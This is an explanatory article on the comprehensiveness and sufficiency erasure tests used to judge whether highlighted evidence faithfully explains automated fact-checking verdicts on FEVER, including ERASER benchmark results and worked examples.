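# Comprehensiveness and sufficiency: erasure tests of highlighted evidence in automated claim verification

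## What does a claim verifier do, and when is its highlighted evidence faithful?

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency test whether an automated fact-checking system's decision depended on the text it highlights as the reason. The comprehensiveness test deletes the highlighted text, and the sufficiency test keeps only that text. Each measures how much the system's confidence in its decision changes.

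A claim verifier is a model that takes a claim and some evidence text and returns a verdict, along with a probability for each possible verdict. Much of the research uses a dataset called FEVER (Fact Extraction and VERification). Fifty annotators produced its 185,445 claims by taking facts from Wikipedia sentences and altering many of them, for example by negating them or swapping one name for another (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018). One claim is "The Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the USA." It is labelled "supported" based on two Wikipedia sentences, both of which are needed. The first places the 1992 Los Angeles riots, also known as the Rodney King riots, in Los Angeles County, and the second, from the county's own page, describes it as the most populous in the country. About 17% of FEVER claims need evidence from more than one sentence.

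The dataset's two other labels are "refuted" and "not enough information" (NEI). *A Review on Fact Extraction and Verification* (Bekoulis, Papagiannopoulou and Deligiannis, 2020) gives the example of a refuted claim that the superhero Rogue appears in Canadian comic books. Wikipedia describes her as appearing in American ones. NEI is for claims that nothing in Wikipedia could support or refute. A sentence calling Shakira a Colombian singer does not refute the claim that she is Canadian, since a person can hold two citizenships, and Thorne and colleagues advised annotators to label such cases NEI. By that standard, the "refuted" label for the Rogue claim looks doubtful, so the border between the two labels is not sharp.

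A full fact-checking system usually works in three steps. It retrieves documents that bear on the claim, picks out the relevant sentences, and passes these with the claim to the verifier. For the Rodney King claim, the verifier might return 0.94 for supported, 0.02 for refuted and 0.04 for NEI (the numbers are invented). These scores add up to one, and the largest gives the verdict. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency apply only to the verification step and don't measure whether the system found the right documents.

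### Convincing highlights and faithful ones

The highlighted part of the evidence is called the rationale. It can consist of whole sentences or individual tokens (words or pieces of words). Researchers judge rationales by their plausibility and faithfulness, which are easy to confuse. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process.

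Highlighted evidence can convince a reader even when it had no effect on the model's verdict. *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* (Schuster, Shah and colleagues, 2019) pairs the claim "Magic Johnson did not play for the Lakers" with evidence that he played point guard for the team for 13 seasons. It also reports that 83% of the occurrences of "did not" in FEVER's training claims are in refuted claims. A verifier that had learned only this pattern would return "refuted" with high probability, whatever the evidence. If a separate program, trained to imitate human annotators, highlighted the words about the 13 seasons, a reader would see a correct verdict beside decisive evidence and be satisfied. But the highlight would not be a faithful account of the verifier, which would have given the same verdict with unrelated evidence.

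Real verifiers are less extreme, but they can still rely partly on something other than the evidence. Schuster and colleagues trained BERT, a widely used language model from 2018, on FEVER claims without evidence. It reached 61.7% accuracy, where always giving the same label would reach 33.3%. They also trained BERT on claims together with evidence and tested it on new supported and refuted pairs, written so that the claim's wording no longer predicted the verdict. Its accuracy fell from 86.2% to 58.3%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Much of the original accuracy must have come from patterns in the data rather than from comparing claims with evidence, and highlighted evidence cannot show the model's reliance on those patterns.

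Faithfulness is also a matter of degree. Any highlight simplifies what happens inside a large network, so every method will produce highlights that differ from the network's actual reasoning on some inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue for asking how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input, rather than sorting methods into faithful and unfaithful.

### Where highlights come from

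Most highlights come from an attribution method, which runs on a trained verifier and gives each input token an importance score. The highest-scoring tokens become the rationale. Four methods are common in the literature.

Attention scores come from inside the model. A model such as BERT builds its representation of each token by mixing in information from the other tokens, and the attention weights set the proportions. In *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020) score each token by the attention weight it receives from a special marker, whose representation the classifier uses for its verdict. They warn against treating these scores as a measure of which words are important, because by the point where these weights apply, each token's representation may already hold information from every other token.

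Gradients measure how much the verdict's score would change if the numbers that represent a token changed very slightly. The larger the change, the higher the token's importance score. This importance score has a clear meaning only for tiny changes, and deleting a word is a larger change.

Mukund Sundararajan and colleagues introduced integrated gradients in 2017 to address a weakness of plain gradients. When a verifier already assigns a verdict a probability near 1, small changes to the input barely affect its output, so even a decisive word can have a gradient near zero. Integrated gradients start from a neutral baseline, such as a blank input, and move in small steps to the real text. The method averages the gradients along the way and multiplies the average by the difference between the real input and the baseline. The resulting token scores add up to the difference between the model's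 outputs on the real text and on the baseline.

LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), approximates the verifier near one input with a simpler model that people can read. It uses only the verifier's inputs and outputs. For text, it makes many copies of the input with different words missing, records the verifier's probability for each, and fits a linear formula to the results, giving more weight to copies close to the original. A word's coefficient in the formula is its score. Because the copies are a random sample, the explanation has some uncertainty, which *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) examines.

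All four can miss how words work together. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, illustrates this with the Rodney King claim. A token method might pick out "Rodney", "California" and "USA", but that list does not show that the verdict depends on matching "Rodney" in the claim with "Rodney" in the evidence, so other methods score pairs of words or phrases.

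Another approach is to give the verdict model only the rationale. In the design of Jain and colleagues, one model trained on full texts assigns importance scores, a simple rule or a second model uses them to select snippets, and a new classifier learns to decide from those snippets alone. Jain and colleagues call the explanation faithful by construction, even if the scores are not faithful, because the classifier receives no other part of the document.

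Glockner, Habernal and Gurevych (2020), in *Why do you think that?*, tried a related design on a version of FEVER with only supported and refuted claims. Their model splits the document into sentences, makes a separate prediction from the claim and each sentence, and keeps the prediction with the highest confidence. For the claim that Joan Crawford has had four marriages, the sentence "Crawford married four times" would be enough. The model averaged 90.1% accuracy, almost the same as the 90.2% for an ordinary BERT verifier that received the whole document.

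The guarantee rules out the unselected sentences as the basis for the verdict, but it does not establish that the selected sentence mattered. Glockner and colleagues note that the verdict may depend on only part of that sentence. The verdict model also receives the claim, and a phrase like "did not" in the claim can decide the verdict. Because some claims are predictable without evidence, their design includes a candidate with the claim and no sentence. The guarantee also does not explain why the selector preferred one sentence to another. Jacovi and Goldberg advise treating "inherently interpretable" as a claim to be verified, and testing such designs in the same way as highlights computed after the verdict.

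### Who needs a faithful highlight

A convincing highlight is enough for some purposes. Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein (2025), in *Show Me the Work*, interviewed ten fact-checking professionals from five continents, who wanted tools to point to the specific evidence behind a verdict. Several meant to check the sources themselves. If a fact-checker reads the highlighted sentence in its source and makes up her own mind, the highlight has been useful as a pointer, and it hardly matters whether the model relied on the same sentence.

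Faithfulness matters a great deal once an editor uses the highlight to judge the verifier. To decide whether to let it sort thousands of claims without review, she needs to know whether its verdicts depend on the evidence or on the phrasing of the claims, and a plausible highlight can hide the difference. The professionals disagreed about this. Some would accept an explanation that was easy to pass on to readers even if it did not show how the tool worked, while another worried that a tool might be "hallucinating the methodology".

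Experiments with the public give a reason to share this worry. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), Warren, Shklovski and colleagues asked 208 crowdworkers to decide whether to use an AI system's fact-checks. Participants rated the underlying evidence as the most useful information, whether or not they also had an explanation. Earlier studies that Warren and colleagues review found that highlighting important words did little to help people judge claims, but could lead them to follow the system when it was wrong. Such highlights make people more confident without informing them, and *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) treats the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations as an ethical issue for much the same reason.

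A rationale can be compared with the evidence that human annotators marked. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark that collects several datasets with human-marked rationales, includes this comparison but classes it as a measure of plausibility, since it does not establish what the model relied on. The Magic Johnson highlight would score perfectly. Conversely, a faithful highlight can score poorly on the kind of mistake that a developer most wants to understand. Suppose a verifier wrongly labels the Rogue claim "supported" because "comic books" occurs in both the claim and the evidence. A faithful highlight would mark "comic books", while a human annotator would mark "American", the word that the model failed to use.

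The evidence that human annotators mark is also incomplete. When Thorne and colleagues had expert annotators search all of Wikipedia for evidence on a sample of claims, they found that the regular annotators had marked about 72% of it. For the claim that Akshay Kumar is an actor, an expert added 34 sentences, most of them film credits. A verifier could reasonably rely on any one of these and still score lower for disagreeing with the regular annotators.

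Unfaithful highlights can also help people make better decisions, so such an improvement doesn't show that the highlights are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with highlighted content words, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights had nothing to do with the model's reasoning.

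### Testing a highlight by erasing it

An erasure test checks a highlight against the model's behaviour, without relying on human opinion about the right evidence. For the Rodney King claim, the test first runs the verifier on the full evidence and records the verdict and its probability. It then deletes the rationale, keeps the claim and the rest of the evidence, and runs the verifier again. If the verdict depended on the deleted words, its probability should fall, and comprehensiveness measures that fall. A separate run keeps the claim and the rationale but deletes all the other evidence. If the rationale was enough for the verdict, the probability should stay about the same, and sufficiency measures how much it drops.

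In the Magic Johnson case, deleting the words about the 13 seasons would not change the probability of "refuted", so the deletion test would show that the highlight is unfaithful. The sufficiency test would not detect this, because a verifier that responds only to "did not" is just as confident with the highlight alone, and the highlight would therefore appear perfectly sufficient.

Deletion tests have already found this kind of behaviour in large language models that cite their own evidence. In *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026) asked such models for verdicts on FEVER claims and the sentences that justified them, then removed those sentences and asked again. When the sentence supporting the claim that Queen is a British rock band formed in London was removed, the model kept its verdict and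 cited an unrelated sentence instead. Across the dataset, which contained only supported and refuted claims, the small open model Llama-3.1-8B kept about 56% of its original accuracy after the first deletion. Deng and colleagues attribute much of this to facts that the model memorised in training. But FEVER's articles often contain more than one sentence that proves a claim, so some of the surviving verdicts may have rested on the remaining evidence.

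## How are comprehensiveness and sufficiency calculated?

Both scores come from a subtraction. DeYoung and colleagues define them in ERASER as follows:

comprehensiveness = m(x)ⱼ − m(x∖r)ⱼ

sufficiency = m(x)ⱼ − m(r)ⱼ

Here m is the model, x is its full input, r is the rationale, and x∖r is the input with the rationale deleted. The subscript j is the verdict that the model gives on the full input, so m(x)ⱼ is the original probability of that verdict. The probability of the same verdict is m(x∖r)ⱼ without the rationale and m(r)ⱼ with only the rationale. A good rationale has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. The name "sufficiency" is awkward because a low score means that the rationale was sufficient.

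For a claim verifier, x contains both the claim and the evidence. If the test erases only evidence, m(r)ⱼ is the probability given both the claim and the rationale. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, instead count the claim as part of a FEVER rationale, so by their formula deleting the rationale also removes the claim.

Suppose a verifier checks the claim that Joan Crawford has had four marriages against a 100-token article (the article's length and the probabilities are invented). Given the full article, it assigns 0.90 to supported, 0.06 to refuted and 0.04 to NEI. An attribution method highlights 20 tokens, including the sentence "Crawford married four times". Without those tokens, the verifier assigns 0.35 to supported, 0.15 to refuted and 0.50 to NEI. With the claim and only those tokens, it assigns 0.84 to supported. Comprehensiveness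 is therefore 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55, and sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.84 = 0.06.

The deletion changed the verdict to NEI, but the calculation still uses the probability of "supported". Subtracting the second run's highest probability from the first's would give 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40, which mixes confidence in two different verdicts. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) state in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that the class the model predicts for the original input stays fixed throughout the comparison.

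That class may not be the correct one. Suppose a verifier wrongly labels the Rogue claim "supported" with a probability of 0.80, and deleting "comic books" from the evidence lowers this to 0.30. The rationale's comprehensiveness is 0.50, which is a good score even though the verdict is wrong.

### Where the two tests came from

Deleting highlighted text began as a way to train models. In *Using "Annotator Rationales" to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007) used movie reviews in which an annotator had highlighted the phrases that made the review positive or negative. They copied each review several times, deleted one highlighted phrase from each copy, and called the copies contrast examples. They trained a linear classifier to be more confident about the original review than about its copies, by a set margin. With 1,600 training reviews, accuracy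 rose from 88.5% to 92.2%.

ERASER's reduced input, x∖r, is made like a contrast example, by deleting a rationale from the input, but the rationale is the model's own rather than an annotator's. Zaidan and colleagues assumed that the annotators' highlights were right and adjusted the model to fit them. Comprehensiveness instead tests the model's highlights, without changing the model.

Zaidan and colleagues also trained ordinary classifiers on reviews with some of the text erased. Removing the highlighted phrases made a classifier less accurate, and training it on only those phrases reduced accuracy even more. Both the highlights and the rest of the text held much of the useful information, which is a reason to measure deletion and retention separately.

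The names "sufficiency" and "comprehensiveness" come from Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*. They studied systems in which one model selects words and a second model predicts a label from them, and they set conditions for an ideal selection. A selection R from a text X is sufficient if it gives the same probabilities for the label Y as the full text:

p(Y | R) = p(Y | X)

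It is comprehensive if the leftover text, Rᶜ, leaves more uncertainty about the label than the selection does, by at least some constant h:

H(Y | Rᶜ) ≥ H(Y | R) + h

H is entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. A further condition limits the selection's length and number of pieces, because otherwise the whole text would qualify.

A selection can meet the sufficiency condition without containing the real evidence. If the selector can work out the label, it can encode the label in its choice of words, for example by choosing the first word of every negative text and the last word of every positive one. The second model can then predict the label perfectly from a word that explains nothing. The real evidence stays in the leftover text, so the selection fails the comprehensiveness condition. Yu and colleagues enforce that condition by training a third model to predict the label from the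 leftover text and training the selector to make that model fail.

The ERASER scores turn these conditions into numbers, but they also change what the test measures. The third model is trained on the leftover text, so it can learn to use any information about the true label that remains there. ERASER instead runs the original verifier on the leftovers, without further training, and records its confidence in its original verdict. If the leftover text contains good evidence that the verifier cannot use, the rationale could fail Yu and colleagues' condition and still earn a high comprehensiveness score. This is an advantage for judging faithfulness, because evidence that the verifier cannot use played no part in its verdict.

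### From token scores to a rationale

Both formulas require a specific set of tokens, but an attribution method scores every token. DeYoung and colleagues therefore take the k_d highest-scoring tokens, where k_d is the average length of the human rationales in dataset d. Human-marked evidence makes up about 20% of a document in their FEVER training data, but less than 7% in BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages.

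Zaman and Belinkov (2022), in *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, point out that this rule gives no guidance where nobody has collected human rationales, and that scores can't be compared across datasets because the lengths differ.

The rule also fits individual claims badly. Four words of evidence are enough for the Crawford claim and the Rodney King claim takes two full sentences, yet both would get a rationale of the same length. A longer rationale usually scores better on both tests. As Carton and colleagues note, a rationale can be full of irrelevant tokens and still score well. In the extreme case, the rationale contains the entire text. Its sufficiency is then zero, because keeping everything changes nothing, and deleting it leaves no evidence. A comparison between two attribution methods is therefore fair only if their rationales are equally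 long.

### Averaging over several lengths

Instead of choosing one length, we can try several and average the results. In *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015), Samek, Binder and colleagues did this for image classifiers. They ranked small regions of a picture by importance and replaced them with random pixels one by one, starting with the most important. After each of 100 steps, they recorded how far the score for the predicted class had fallen. With a good ranking, most of the fall comes early. The average fall across all the steps is the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC.

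DeYoung and colleagues adapted the method to text, using the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens:

AOPC comprehensiveness = 1/(|B| + 1) × Σ [m(x)ⱼ − m(x∖rₖ)ⱼ], summed from k = 0 to |B|

B is the set of lengths, so |B| is 5, and rₖ contains the highest-scoring tokens up to the k-th length, so r₃ is the top 10%. An average FEVER document in ERASER has about 327 tokens in 12 sentences, which makes the five lengths roughly 3, 16, 33, 65 and 163 tokens. The first two are shorter than an average sentence. Since all five lengths count equally, the few highest-ranked tokens have a large effect on AOPC.

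For the Crawford claim, the calculation might look like this (the numbers are again invented):

| Tokens in rationale | "Supported" after deleting them | Fall | "Supported" when keeping only them | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.12 |
| 20 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.84 | 0.06 |
| 50 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.89 | 0.01 |

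The falls after deletion add up to 1.82. Dividing by six gives an AOPC comprehensiveness of 0.30.

The divisor is six because the sum starts at k = 0, where the rationale is empty. Deleting an empty rationale doesn't change the input, so this term is always zero and lowers the average, which would otherwise be 0.36. It also limits the score for this claim to five sixths of 0.90, or 0.75, even if the probability falls to zero at every other length.

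DeYoung and colleagues say the formula for sufficiency is analogous, but its k = 0 term is not zero. An empty rationale leaves the verifier with only the claim, which lowers the probability by 0.70 in the example. AOPC sufficiency is 0.28 with this term and 0.19 if the average covers only the five real lengths. Zaman and Belinkov describe the AOPC scores as averages over the five bins, which suggests that they leave the term out. Including the term cannot change which of two attribution methods scores better on the same verifier and claims, because the term is the same for both. It does change the scores, so a reader comparing AOPC values from two papers should check that both used the same divisor.

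An AOPC value also depends on the verifier. If a verdict rests on one word, deleting that word can remove most of the confidence at the first step. If it rests on 30 words, the confidence may fall slowly even when the attribution method has ranked every word correctly. *Normalized AOPC* (2024) shows that both scores get worse as a model relies on more features, and that interactions between features limit the best score any ranking can reach. Samek and colleagues compared their rankings with a random order, and DeYoung and colleagues report scores for random rankings, averaged over ten runs. This baseline shows whether an attribution method beats chance on the same verifier, but it does not make scores comparable between verifiers.

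### Evidence that overlaps and evidence that works only together

The scores are easiest to interpret when one passage decides the verdict, but for many claims no single passage does. Thorne and colleagues report that annotators marked more than one sentence as appropriate evidence for about 32% of FEVER claims. That figure may include claims whose sentences support the verdict only in combination.

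Suppose the evidence for the claim that Akshay Kumar is an actor has two relevant sentences. One calls him an actor, and the other says that he starred in the comedy *Hera Pheri*. Either sentence is enough to support the claim, but the Rodney King claim needs both of its sentences. The table gives invented scores for rationales with one or both sentences. The original probability of "supported" is 0.95 for the Kumar claim and 0.94 for the Rodney King claim.

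| Claim and rationale | After deletion | Comprehensiveness | Rationale only | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar, one sentence | 0.94 | 0.01 | 0.94 | 0.01 |
| Kumar, both sentences | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| Rodney King, one sentence | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.64 |
| Rodney King, both sentences | 0.20 | 0.74 | 0.93 | 0.01 |

Deleting one of the Kumar sentences barely changes the probability, because the other still supports the claim. The comprehensiveness of 0.01 could mean that the verifier used both sentences, that it used one and switched to the other after the deletion, or that the highlighted sentence never mattered. Deleting each sentence separately and then both together helps to tell these cases apart. If only the joint deletion lowers the probability, either sentence can replace the other.

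For the Rodney King claim, the single sentence fails the sufficiency test, as it should. But its comprehensiveness is 0.62, not far below the complete rationale's 0.74, because the argument fails if either half is removed. DeYoung and colleagues describe comprehensiveness as testing whether the rationale includes all the features needed for the prediction, yet here a rationale that leaves out half of them still gets a high score. Comprehensiveness really tests whether the verdict depends on something in the rationale, and Carton and colleagues give "necessity" as another name for it.

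ERASER's version of FEVER avoids some of these cases because DeYoung and colleagues removed claims with support in more than one document, which excludes the Rodney King claim. The dataset still has claims whose evidence sentences overlap or depend on each other within one article.

Carton and colleagues give an example from FEVER in which the claim is that *No Way Out* was released in 1997. The evidence names the album in one sentence and gives the release date in the next, which refers to the album only as "it". The human rationale left out the title. When the model received only that rationale and the claim, the probability of its original verdict fell by 0.995. A person can easily guess what "it" refers to, but the model's verdict depended on the title.

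Carton and colleagues detect such patterns by removing random tokens from a rationale in steps of 5% and recalculating both scores, normalised for the model's behaviour on empty input. Each removed token goes back into the leftover text. If the rationale contains duplicate evidence, it stays sufficient through many removals, but comprehensiveness gets worse quickly because each returned token can support the verdict by itself. If the tokens depend on each other, sufficiency gets worse quickly and comprehensiveness slowly.

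Human rationales for movie reviews showed the pattern of duplicate evidence. On FEVER, both scores got worse quickly. In Carton and colleagues' key for interpreting the scores, this pattern indicates a concise rationale, but they also describe FEVER's comprehensiveness curve as a sign of irrelevant tokens. The key's interpretation is more convincing, since removing irrelevant tokens should make little difference to either score.

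### Subtracting one score from the other

The verifier's original confidence, m(x)ⱼ or c for short, limits both scores. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) show in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* that comprehensiveness must lie between c − 1 and c. Sufficiency has the same range in ERASER's convention, with c − 1 as its best value. If a verifier gives its verdict a probability of 0.40, no rationale can have a comprehensiveness above 0.40, while at a probability of 0.99 the limit is 0.99. An average score over many claims therefore partly reflects how confident the verifier is.

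Subtracting sufficiency from comprehensiveness cancels the original confidence:

comprehensiveness − sufficiency = [m(x)ⱼ − m(x∖r)ⱼ] − [m(x)ⱼ − m(r)ⱼ] = m(r)ⱼ − m(x∖r)ⱼ

Subtracting sufficiency from comprehensiveness compares the rationale directly with the leftover text. For the Crawford claim with 20 highlighted tokens, the difference is 0.84 − 0.35 = 0.49. Because both terms are probabilities, the difference cannot exceed 1, and it reaches 1 only if the verifier gives the verdict a probability of 1 with the rationale alone and 0 without it. In an AOPC average, the original probability cancels at each of the five lengths but not at k = 0, where the difference is the probability with no evidence minus the original probability. If the k = 0 term is left out, the original probability cancels from the whole average.

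A single number is convenient for ranking methods, but it hides whether evidence is overlapping or interdependent. With one Kumar sentence as the rationale, the difference is 0.94 − 0.94 = 0. With one Rodney King sentence, it is 0.30 − 0.32 = −0.02. The two results are almost the same, although the Kumar sentence was enough for the verdict and the Rodney King sentence was not. The Magic Johnson verifier, which responds only to "did not" in the claim, would also get zero. Reporting both scores distinguishes the Rodney King case from the other two, but the Kumar and Magic Johnson cases still can't be told apart.

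The scores can also rank the same two rationales in opposite orders. Shanklin and colleagues prove this with a small artificial model that has four input features, labelled 1 to 4. After rescaling to probabilities, the full input gives 1.00 for the predicted class, and two rationales of equal length compare as follows:

| Rationale | Rationale only | Sufficiency | After deletion | Comprehensiveness |
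|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features 2 and 3 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Features 3 and 4 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

Features 2 and 3 do better on sufficiency, but features 3 and 4 do better on comprehensiveness. The tests disagree because they measure different things, not because the model behaves oddly, since adding a feature never lowers its score. Sufficiency is more useful for finding a short extract that can stand in for the whole article, and comprehensiveness for finding which text the verdict depended on.

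### Negative values and reversed signs

Either score can be negative. Negative comprehensiveness means that the verifier's confidence in its verdict rose when the rationale was removed. DeYoung and colleagues call this counter-intuitive, since the rationale is supposed to be the reason for the verdict. It can happen if the attribution method highlights words that count against the verdict, perhaps because it measures how strongly a word affects the output but not in which direction.

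Negative sufficiency means that the verifier is more confident with the rationale alone than with all the evidence. Suppose the Crawford article also mentions three divorces, and the verifier treats this as a sign that she did not marry four times. Keeping only "Crawford married four times" might then raise the probability of "supported" from 0.90 to 0.97, giving a sufficiency of −0.07. In ERASER, for example, LIME's average sufficiency on BoolQ was −0.154.

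It is debatable whether −0.07 is better than zero. In ERASER, lower is always better, so a negative value counts as better than an exact match with the original probability. Under Yu and colleagues' definition, the rationale should give the same probabilities as the full text, so −0.07 would be a small failure. There is a good case for their view when the aim is faithfulness, because if the divorces lowered the verifier's confidence, they were part of how it reached 0.90, and a highlight without them is incomplete.

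Negative values can also hide poor results when scores are averaged. Two claims with sufficiency scores of 0.40 and −0.40 average zero, which looks perfect even though neither rationale reproduced the original confidence. Carton and colleagues set negative differences to zero before averaging because, in their view, no rationale should count as more than fully sufficient. The average for these two claims is then 0.20.

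Like Hsia and colleagues, they also reverse the scale for sufficiency, so that higher is better for both scores. The last column gives the original Crawford result under each convention, where the probability fell from 0.90 to 0.84.

| Source | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Better sufficiency | Crawford sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeYoung and colleagues | m(x)ⱼ − m(x∖r)ⱼ | m(x)ⱼ − m(r)ⱼ | Lower | 0.06 |
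| Carton and colleagues | max(0, m(x)ⱼ − m(x∖r)ⱼ) | 1 − max(0, m(x)ⱼ − m(r)ⱼ) | Higher | 0.94 |
| Hsia and colleagues | m(x)ⱼ − m(x∖r)ⱼ | m(r)ⱼ − m(x)ⱼ | Higher | −0.06 |

Changing the sign converts Hsia and colleagues' sufficiency scores to the ERASER convention. Subtracting Carton and colleagues' scores from 1 converts those too, but cannot recover the negative values they set to zero. Confusing the conventions can reverse the interpretation of a result. Carton and colleagues report a sufficiency of 0.005 for the *No Way Out* rationale, which would be almost perfect on the ERASER scale, but the converted score is 0.995, close to the worst possible.

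## What did the ERASER benchmark find on FEVER?

The ERASER benchmark, published in 2020, compared three attribution methods with random highlighting on FEVER. Only LIME's highlights clearly beat random ones on both comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Attention did no better than chance on either test. Gradients did slightly better than chance on comprehensiveness and slightly worse on sufficiency. All three methods explained the same BERT-based verifier, a small model by today's standards.

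### The data

ERASER uses an easier version of FEVER than the original. DeYoung and colleagues kept only supported and refuted claims, so the verifier has no suitable label for an article whose evidence is missing. They also left out claims with evidence from different pages, which Bekoulis and colleagues report make up about 12% of the full dataset. ERASER's version has 97,957 claims for training, 6,122 for validation and 6,111 for testing. Each claim comes with the Wikipedia article that contains its evidence, so the verifier doesn't have to search for the article.

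The claims cover only 4,099 articles, with about 27 claims per article. An article on Joan Crawford might be paired with one claim about her marriages and another about her films, so a good highlight depends on the claim. No article appears in more than one of the three sets, so a verifier can't score well on the test claims by memorising articles during training.

FEVER's annotators marked whole sentences as evidence. A marked passage in the training data averages about 31 of an article's roughly 327 tokens. To check these markings, members of the ERASER team marked the evidence in 24 articles themselves. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when two people agree perfectly. Kappa was 0.854, the highest of the six datasets they checked, though FEVER's sample was also the smallest. DeYoung and colleagues treat FEVER's evidence as more or less complete,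 but Deng and colleagues dispute this.

### The scores

DeYoung and colleagues passed each article and claim through BERT and then through an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text in order. BERT accepts at most 512 tokens at a time, so they used the LSTM to join several stretches of a longer article. A final attention layer combined the results into one representation for the verdict. The verifier's F1 score, which balances precision and recall, was 0.870 averaged over the two labels.

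ERASER ranked the tokens by attention, gradients and LIME, with random rankings for comparison. The comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores are AOPC averages over five cutoffs, from the top 1% to the top 50% of tokens.

| Ranking | Agreement with human evidence (AUPRC) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.235 | 0.037 | 0.122 |
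| Gradients | 0.232 | 0.059 | 0.136 |
| LIME | 0.291 | 0.212 | 0.014 |
| Random | 0.244 | 0.034 | 0.122 |

AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, measures plausibility. It is high when the tokens that annotators marked are near the top of the ranking. A random ranking scores roughly the proportion of tokens marked, so it gets 0.244 here.

On FEVER, attention's comprehensiveness is 0.003 above random, and its sufficiency is the same as random to three decimal places. DeYoung and colleagues give no margins of error, and a gap of 0.003 is too small to count as an advantage. By these tests, highlighting the words this verifier attended to most would have revealed no more about its verdicts than highlighting words at random. DeYoung and colleagues suggest that, across the benchmark, attention may be plausible without being faithful, because it agreed with human evidence better than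 the other methods did. That description doesn't fit FEVER, where attention's agreement with human evidence, measured by AUPRC, was slightly below random.

LIME's sufficiency of 0.014 means that its highlights alone almost preserved the verifier's original confidence on average. Subtracting sufficiency from comprehensiveness compares the verifier's confidence on the highlights with its confidence on the leftover text. The result is 0.198 for LIME but negative for attention, gradients and random tokens, so for those three the verifier was on average more confident with the leftovers than with the highlights. This comparison is demanding because the leftovers are much longer than the highlights at most of the five lengths.

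In the random row, the verifier's confidence fell by an average of 0.122 when it was given only randomly chosen tokens, compared with 0.330 for movie reviews and 0.487 for e-SNLI, a dataset of short sentence pairs. DeYoung and colleagues list FEVER with these two among the datasets where random removal is particularly damaging, but the drop on FEVER was much smaller. One possible reason is that the verifier's confidence came partly from the claim.

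A comprehensiveness score is hard to interpret without the random row. *ICE* (2026) gives an example from outside fact-checking, covering 120 combinations of language model, reasoning task and measure. It compared a pass mark of 0.5 for ERASER's comprehensiveness with a test of whether explanations beat random tokens. The two methods disagreed in 44% of cases, and in 92% of those disagreements the explanation passed only on the ERASER score. Removing almost any tokens damaged the output, so random highlights scored about as well as the explanations.

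### Why LIME has an advantage

LIME leads partly because it scores words by deleting some of them and recording the verdict's probability, which is approximately what the comprehensiveness test measures. Attention and gradient scores do not come from deletions.

LIME still deserves some credit for its result, because deleting words and watching the verdict is a sensible way to find out which words the verdict depends on. But the result is weak evidence that LIME would also win a different kind of test. If the verifier responds oddly to missing words, LIME's word scores will reflect that, and LIME will do better on the erasure tests as a result. A method that searches directly for the highlight with the best erasure score would have an even larger advantage.

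LIME had the highest comprehensiveness on six of ERASER's seven datasets, but on Evidence Inference, a collection of medical trial reports, it scored 0.006 compared with 0.046 for gradients. Those reports average 4,761 tokens, so LIME has to estimate thousands of word scores from a limited sample of deletions. This may explain its low score, although the verifier for that dataset was also poor, with an F1 of 0.429.

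### The systems that ERASER did not test

ERASER also includes systems that first select a rationale, then predict the verdict from only the claim and that rationale. DeYoung and colleagues regarded these rationales as inherently faithful, so they reported only agreement with human evidence and did not calculate comprehensiveness or sufficiency. They add that treating the rationales as faithful assumes the selecting and predicting models are independent.

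The best of these systems on FEVER used two BERT models. DeYoung and colleagues trained the first to recognise the sentences that annotators had marked, and the second to give a verdict from such sentences. This BERT-to-BERT pipeline had a verdict F1 of 0.877, slightly above the 0.870 of the verifier that read whole articles. Its token F1, which measures the overlap between its rationales and human evidence, was 0.812. This score can't fairly be compared with LIME's AUPRC of about 0.29, because the measures are different and the pipeline, unlike LIME, had the advantages of learning from human markings and outputting whole sentences.

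The exemption is reasonable for sufficiency because the second model's only evidence is the rationale, so keeping only the rationale changes nothing and the score is always zero. Comprehensiveness would still be informative, because deleting the rationale would leave the second model with only the claim, and the fall in probability would measure how much the selected sentence had added.

*Diagnostics-Guided Explanation Generation* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2021) reports a verdict accuracy of 87.8% for the pipeline, which falls to 78.1% when a correct verdict counts only if the system also found a complete set of evidence. The pipeline therefore reached the right verdict without a complete set of evidence for nearly one claim in ten.

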